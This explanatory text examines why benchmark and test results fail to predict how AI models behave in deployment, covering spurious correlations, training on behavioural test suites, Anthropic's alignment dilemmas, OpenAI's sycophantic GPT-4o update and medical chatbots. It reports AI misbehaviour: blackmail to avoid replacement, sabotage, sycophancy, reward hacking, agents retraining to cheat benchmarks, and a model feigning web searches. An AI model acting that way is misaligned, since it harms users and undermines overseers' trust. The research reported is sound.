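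In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such reversals in real data. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to detect whether anything was wrong, and tested them on a fifth. The models' standard accuracy and their accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an optimisation program to search for test images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the test set, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher standard accuracy tended to do worse on those images.

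The reversal also appeared in models the program had not used in its search, and random subsets did not produce it. But because the program chose the images for this property, the result does not show that any hospital receives such a mix. The subset is hard to describe in medical terms. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of its images, compared with 61% of the whole test set. In a dataset of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images.

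The choice of test data may explain why reversals rarely show up in averages. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular datasets for testing natural shifts lack changes that make shortcuts harmful. A straight-line relationship in accuracy on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that models don't use shortcuts.

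A line can fit models from 55% to 90% accuracy very well and still help little in choosing between two at 88%. The copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seed varied little on ObjectNet but much more on pixelated images, so a tight relationship on one shift does not guarantee similar behaviour on another.

### Web-trained and vision-language models

Artificial corruptions have become less useful for testing how models handle unfamiliar images, because newer models train on huge web collections that already contain blurred and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that scores on the older tests were levelling off near the maximum, and designed six new distortions that web images were unlikely to contain. The best models matched or beat the best human observers even on these distortions.

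Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still lose accuracy when the images are altered. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters under 133 artificial changes. On a benchmark of general visual questions, a strong change in brightness reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, reduced it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions did. Some changes that resized or warped the image reduced accuracy by up to 34 points.

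Accuracy on unaltered images did not predict these failures well. Four of the models scored between 88.4% and 89.1% on such images, but one lost more than a tenth of its accuracy under 5 of the changes, two did under 6, and the fourth did under 11. Saxena and colleagues did not compare these results with errors on naturally different photographs, so the losses cannot be used to predict those errors. They can still reveal faults that matter in use. For example, software often resizes images before a model receives them, and developers can check whether their own software causes the same loss.

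Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the images they had selected for reversals. For these models, the correlations between standard and shifted accuracy were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00 across five datasets. The researchers caution against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either set of images, or may have trained on both. Many of the datasets are public.

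## Models trained to pass the tests

Training on artificial corruptions made image classifiers much better at handling those corruptions, but hardly more robust on new photographs. Something similar can happen when developers try to fix a failure that a behavioural test suite found in a language model by training the model on more examples like the failing ones. The failure rate on the suite will almost certainly fall, but the model may only have learned what the suite's examples have in common, as Bhatt and colleagues' offensive-content detector apparently had.

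### HateCheck as training data

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published *HateCheck*, a test suite for programs that detect hate speech. It has 3,728 cases covering 29 behaviours in 11 classes, including threats, negation and altered spelling. They chose the behaviours after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Some cases are hateful, and others only look hateful, such as "No [group] deserves to die." The cases target seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

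In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on labelled tweets and then on about half of the HateCheck cases. In the easiest condition, they split the cases at random, so the test sentences were new but covered behaviours that were also in the training cases. In the harder conditions, they removed one behaviour, one class of behaviours or one target group from the training cases and measured accuracy on the cases they had removed. They repeated this for every behaviour, class and group.

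Accuracy rose sharply on the behaviours the model was trained on. It also rose on missing groups and missing behaviours. On missing classes it fell slightly, by an amount consistent with chance. So the model improved on an unfamiliar kind of negation only if it had been trained on another kind. The improvement on missing groups is the least surprising, because the cases for every group use the same templates, with only the group's name changed.

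After training on HateCheck, the models did significantly worse on ordinary tweets. Some individual errors suggest why. HateCheck contains hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a trick for getting past filters, but no harmless sentences written that way. For a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship in spaced-out letters, the probability the model gave the correct label fell from 98% before the training to 1% afterwards. But the training also corrected the model's label for a tweet abusing men, a group that HateCheck does not cover. Luz de Araujo and Roth picked these tweets from those with the largest changes, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

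### Practised and unfamiliar behaviours on three tasks

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the experiment to CheckList's suites for sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions on Quora, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They added a harder condition that left out one of CheckList's three test types. They also compared training on the suite alone with training on a mixture of suite cases and ordinary examples.

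Their published scores combine a model's ordinary score *a* with its average pass rate *s* on the suite. The combined score *G* is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, and rearranging it gives the pass rate:

$$G = \frac{2as}{a+s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{aG}{2a-G}$$

The table shows pass rates calculated in this way, in per cent. Every model had first trained on ordinary examples.

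| Task and further training | Ordinary score | Practised behaviours | Missing behaviours | Missing classes | Missing test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: none | 91.7 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Sentiment: suite only | 82.3 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| Sentiment: mixture | 90.8 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
| Duplicate questions: none | 91.3 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Duplicate questions: suite only | 89.4 | 98 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
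| Duplicate questions: mixture | 91.8 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| Reading: none | 84.6 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Reading: suite only | 3.8 | about 90 | 45 | 34 | 24 |
| Reading: mixture | 83.4 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

The gains were largest on behaviours the models were trained on and shrank as the test cases became less like the training cases. In sentiment analysis, a good part of the improvement carried over even to classes left out of training. In reading comprehension, training only on the test suite lowered the pass rate on everything the model had not been trained on.

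That reading model also gave the exact right answer to only 3.8% of ordinary questions, down from 84.6% before. A model can pass invariance tests by always answering with the first word of the passage, or with a full stop, because its answer then stays the same. Some of the reading models did this on both invariance tests and ordinary passages, while still answering the template questions correctly. A sentiment model trained only on tests that compare two outputs learned a similar shortcut and labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were.

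Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of this damage. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried eight training methods on each task. The average ordinary score was 89.2 before training on the suites, 67.5 after suite-only training and 88.0 after training on the mixture. Even without the mixture, three of the eight methods avoided the collapse on reading, keeping the ordinary score above 83%.

The mixture preserved the model's existing abilities but did not reliably extend the repair to other kinds of failure. In sentiment analysis, 20 of the 24 combinations of training method and data significantly improved the combined score for classes left out of training, but in reading comprehension none did. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests until better methods exist.

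### Teaching Claude with dilemmas and with advice

A larger model than BERT might draw a more general lesson from the same kind of examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent, able to take actions such as sending emails, and has an unethical way to achieve its goal. In one scenario, Claude learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The other scenarios offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

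Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. They then produced another version of the transcripts by adding an instruction that told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and be transparent. They deleted the instruction before training. The replies in this version were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.

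In the third dataset, "difficult advice", Claude advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. None of the examples puts the AI itself in a dilemma. The replies follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
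| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on these tests. To tell them apart, Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The researchers therefore consider it risky to train on cases like those in the tests, since this can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

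Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in size and in much of their other training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

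Using training data that differed from the test was not enough by itself. To create the advice dataset, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to match the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training. They think the rewritten replies work because the model learns the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which contained test-like dilemmas, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

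*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) provides related evidence that good examples alone do not determine what a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models the same alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. This resembles underspecification, in which models can differ because of a random seed, except that developers can choose the documents.

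The results for the advice dataset may somewhat overstate how well it works. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same dilemmas, so the best score may be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could easily explain a difference of one or two percentage points between the best datasets. The audit also covers only a limited set of artificial situations.

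Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from another team at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging summary: alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some training data whose effects carried over to very different situations, but they had to search for it, and their first attempts mostly failed.

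### Automated researchers and a hidden benchmark

Developers can automate the search for better training data. This makes it easier to overfit the tests, because a program can try hundreds of fixes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure but never the test questions.

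For each benchmark *b*, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but an overall score of zero. This makes it harder to do well by exploiting a single benchmark. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception.

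That figure comes from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, so Chen and colleagues made further checks. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. It differed from the visible ones in scenario, subject or format. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the hidden benchmark required the model to use tools, unlike the visible ones. For power seeking, it consisted of text adventures that were not in the visible set.

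They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model writes a new scenario and talks to the tested model to try to provoke the failure. A language model then grades the conversation. Finally, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The top method for each failure beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further checks also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and the gains persisted in larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of the visible benchmarks probably mattered. However, good benchmark scores did not guarantee good audit results. In an extra experiment that required more novel methods, the benchmark scores equalled or exceeded the earlier ones, but the Petri results were much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

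The check for side effects was weaker. A method failed only if it left the model scoring clearly below the original on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of ten points could go undetected. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. The fixes may have made the models less useful in ways that a larger test would have detected.

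### From incidents to tests

Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks and audits as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and the other tests in these experiments are also proxies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving a model on evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is evidence that repairs can carry over to use, although the report gives no figures for the improvement.

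Tests built from real incidents are more likely than templates to resemble the inputs the model will receive later. They can still be too narrow, because a model may learn to avoid one incident without becoming less likely to cause a slightly different one. A developer can check for this by building the training cases from some of the incidents and keeping others, preferably with different circumstances, for the final test.

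### What a held-back test has to change

A held-back test is a set of cases that developers keep out of training to check a repair. New sentences from the templates used in training are a poor choice. After being trained only on the suite, the sentiment model passed almost all of those, but only 80% of tests from classes left out of training and 55% of tests of a type left out of training. Held-back cases can distinguish a repair from memorisation only if they differ from the training cases in whatever the model could have memorised, such as the wording, the situation or the form of the answer.

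Some held-back cases should look like the training cases but require the opposite answer. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes the meaning. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models trained on one of these kinds of question could get every question of the other kind wrong, because they had learned to give one answer to any question with that sentence pattern. Harmless tweets with spaced-out letters would have tested the hate speech detector for the same problem.

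Other cases should look different but require the same skill. For the hypothetical email program, these could be handwritten letters and crooked scans from real customers. The developers also need a sample of ordinary emails, because a program could pass a test made up only of letters by sending everything to the department that usually receives them.

The developers then have to avoid using the held-back test to choose between repairs. Suppose they train 50 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and test each one on 200 held-back cases. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will be about 5.5% on average. If the developers pick that version and report its score, they will appear to have nearly halved the failure rate, although its true rate is still 10%.

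Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes tried to exploit this kind of luck. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved training the same model again in the hope of a better score. None of the flagged methods were reported among the best. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer an independent test for those methods. They relied on Petri as the independent test because they had not used its results to select anything.

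In a later experiment, they had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri scores directly. The resulting model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimising for Petri scores, this result is weaker evidence of a general repair than the earlier audits were. Confirming a general repair would require a new audit that was not used in the search.

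## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A held-back test can only catch a failure that somebody has thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in tests and in a trial with real users. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI used the word for any attempt to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, including agreeing with them when they are wrong.

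OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was a quick but limited fix, since a system prompt affects a model's behaviour less than training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

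Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident. Neither of the company's two posts estimates how many replies were sycophantic or how many people they harmed.

### What each check measured

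OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

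The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, along with responses to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. If a user with no malicious intent asked whether to quit a job tonight, an enthusiastic "yes" would probably not have broken any rule these tests checked.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

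Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But some said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts.

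The expert testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how far to trust such a warning. Their unease was at least a good reason to look for the cause before releasing the model, for example by reading a sample of replies to people asking for personal advice.

### Changes that combined badly

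OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several weighted reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

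Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings favour the flattering reply by two points. If the primary signal has weight *w* and the ratings have the rest, the candid reply leads by

$$w \cdot 1 - (1-w) \cdot 2 = 3w - 2$$

The candid reply therefore wins as long as *w* is above two thirds. If *w* starts at 0.9 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.1, any one change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but all three together reduce *w* to 0.6, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but its checks did not measure sycophancy.

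The company called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### An untested behaviour and a misleading measure of success

Two things went wrong in testing, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. First, nobody tested the candidate model for sycophancy before release, although published tests existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues had found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues had studied sycophancy in five AI assistants.

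Those tests might still have missed much of what happened in April. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" A model can pass that test and still encourage someone's anger at a relative. ELEPHANT, a newer benchmark, comes closer to the April behaviour by measuring whether a model validates users' feelings and views or accepts their framing of a situation without question.

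Test results also depend on which situations the test covers. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that many of the recent models it compared were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. A test suite made up of workplace conflicts would therefore probably understate sycophancy. After the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused on people's growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

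The second gap was in the A/B test. Its inputs came from real users, so it largely avoided the problems of unrealistic prompts and wrong shares that affect most test suites. But it measured whether people liked the replies. Let *s* be the share of sycophantic replies, *a*₁ the approval rate for those replies and *a*₀ the approval rate for all others. Overall approval is then

$$A = a_0 + s\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

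If users prefer sycophantic replies, approval rises as the failure becomes more common. For example, if users approve of 80% of sycophantic replies and 70% of other replies, an update that raises the sycophantic share from 5% to 25% raises overall approval from 70.5% to 72.5%. A larger A/B test would only make the developers more confident that the update was an improvement.

The A/B test was also not independent of the training. User ratings were one of the new rewards and are also one of the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up could be expected to do well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident calls this reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure used to reward a model without achieving what it is supposed to represent.

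A sycophancy test would have filled the first gap, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether a worse sycophancy score mattered more than happier users. Users' preferences alone can't settle this. Some users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly people can become attached to a model. The protesters may have missed GPT-4o's flattery, or other things about it.

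### Did later test scores match behaviour in use?

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came only from expert judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

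OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports sycophancy results from an offline test and from real use. The offline test used fixed messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad reply. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI then measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users.

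The test therefore predicted the size of the improvement quite well. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model could have learned to score better on the test without becoming less sycophantic in use. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is evidence of a broader improvement, but it is weaker evidence if the same grader, or one that misses the same kinds of sycophancy, scored the replies in both training and use. The result also shows that an A/B test can detect sycophancy if developers count sycophantic replies instead of users who approve.

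This is a single comparison between two models, and OpenAI called its measurement of sycophancy in deployment preliminary. The company published only the relative fall in sycophancy, not how common it was before or after. The offline score can't be used to estimate those rates, because the test messages were chosen to provoke sycophancy.

The system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant contain no sycophancy scores, but they cover two related problems that OpenAI had begun testing for in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025). These are emotional reliance, where a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, and how a model responds to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares each new model with its predecessor, offline and in early A/B tests.

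| New model and problem | Acceptable replies in tests, before and after | Change in early use |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 94.4% → 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 46.6% → 68.4% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 98.6% → 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 81.2% → 78.5% | Better, high confidence |

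Test scores and measurements in use moved in the same direction in only two of the four cases. They moved in opposite directions in the only case where OpenAI had high confidence in the change in use. The test score fell by less than three points in that case, which could be chance, so this is only weak evidence that the test was misleading. But a real difference would not be surprising, because the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, which makes them close to the worst case. A model can get worse at recovering from such conversations while doing better in the ordinary ones that make up most of its traffic.

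GPT-5.3 Instant also did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's self-harm tests, but the company saw no increase in bad replies during trials with users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) promises to investigate "the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months later, repeats the promise.

A test that shows no increase in a rare failure is not very reassuring. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found unsafe replies about self-harm in about 5 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 responses would contain about five such replies, too few to distinguish a 50% increase from chance.

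Their study does not track sycophancy either, but it does track emotional reliance. Its rate in deployment rose from 12.6 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 32.1 for GPT-5.4, although a forecast based on real conversations was 10.6. The close match for GPT-5 is encouraging, but later results on related behaviour give little reason to expect such a match every time.

### A habit of mentioning goblins

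OpenAI's models later picked up a much less serious habit, also from a reward. They began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the investigation to include them. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

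This did not seem alarming, and no test score had dropped. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and replies using the one called "Nerdy" made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. These replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

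The company then compared replies with and without the creature words on the same training tasks. A reward for the Nerdy style tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the rewarded replies became training examples for later models. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other creatures the model mentioned out of habit.

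Sycophancy was a known risk that OpenAI could have tested for before the April update. Hardly anyone would have thought to test how often a model used the word "goblin", although counting was easy once people had noticed the word. The same is true of calculator hacking, another unexpected habit that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

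OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

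## Medical chatbots tested alone, with simulated patients and with people

A medical chatbot receives only what the user types, and its advice helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. Testing the model alone therefore can't reveal failures that arise from how people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between models tested alone and models used by people, in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK.

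### The same models with and without people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about symptoms that someone might have at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing among five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named all the conditions they thought relevant, and the researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually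 the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

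The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people in identifying conditions, because longer lists tend to score better. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model told to name all of them may well name more. The gap in choosing the level of care does not have this problem, since everyone had to pick one option. That gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

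### Where the information was lost

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers checked which conditions the chatbots had mentioned in the conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although its lead over the others in conversation could be due to chance.

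The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. So more was lost after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition than before. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, *u* the share of users who then name one, and *v* the share who name one although the chatbot did not. The share of correct final answers is

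$$m\,u + (1-m)\,v$$

If *v* is zero and a third of the final answers are correct, *u* is about 0.48, and any higher *v* would make *u* lower. If the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, as they did when tested alone, and users had used it in their final answers at the same rate, only about 46% of those answers would have been correct, roughly the control group's level. Better questions from the chatbot would therefore solve only part of the problem.

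The choice was difficult for users because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users named at the end, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the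 same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one case, two people given the same scenario both told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache and a stiff neck and that light bothered them. The chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Emergency care was right, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person mentioned the most useful detail, that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of such bleeding. The advice to rest was still poor, since the symptoms both people described can indicate meningitis, another condition on the doctors' list.

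### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers could have tried to predict these results with a benchmark. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the relevant questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

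The benchmark score was higher than people's accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy in choosing the level of care in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark scores couldn't be corrected by subtracting a constant, or used to predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Some of the scores are rough because they are based on few questions, with only six for tinnitus.

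Testing a chatbot with a simulated user, played by another language model, is more realistic because the chatbot has to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words and consult one of the three chatbots. GPT-4o then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all.

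| Who answered | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced much of the drop in accuracy in identifying conditions, but none of the drop in choosing the right level of care. The simulated patients also behaved less variably than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

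The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict human accuracy in each scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rose one point for each one-point rise in simulated accuracy. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+, so simulated accuracy did not predict human accuracy. For the level of care, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, which Bean and colleagues call weakly predictive.

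Those last three slopes suggest that a developer might have used the simulation to guess which scenarios people would find hardest, though not to estimate how often people would choose the wrong care. Since nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, each slope is roughly the difference in human accuracy between the scenarios that simulated patients got right and those they got wrong, which was about 33 percentage points for GPT-4o. Even this use is uncertain, because there were only ten scenarios. The margin of error on GPT-4o's slope was 0.25, and the other two slopes could be zero. The researchers also registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests without people later.

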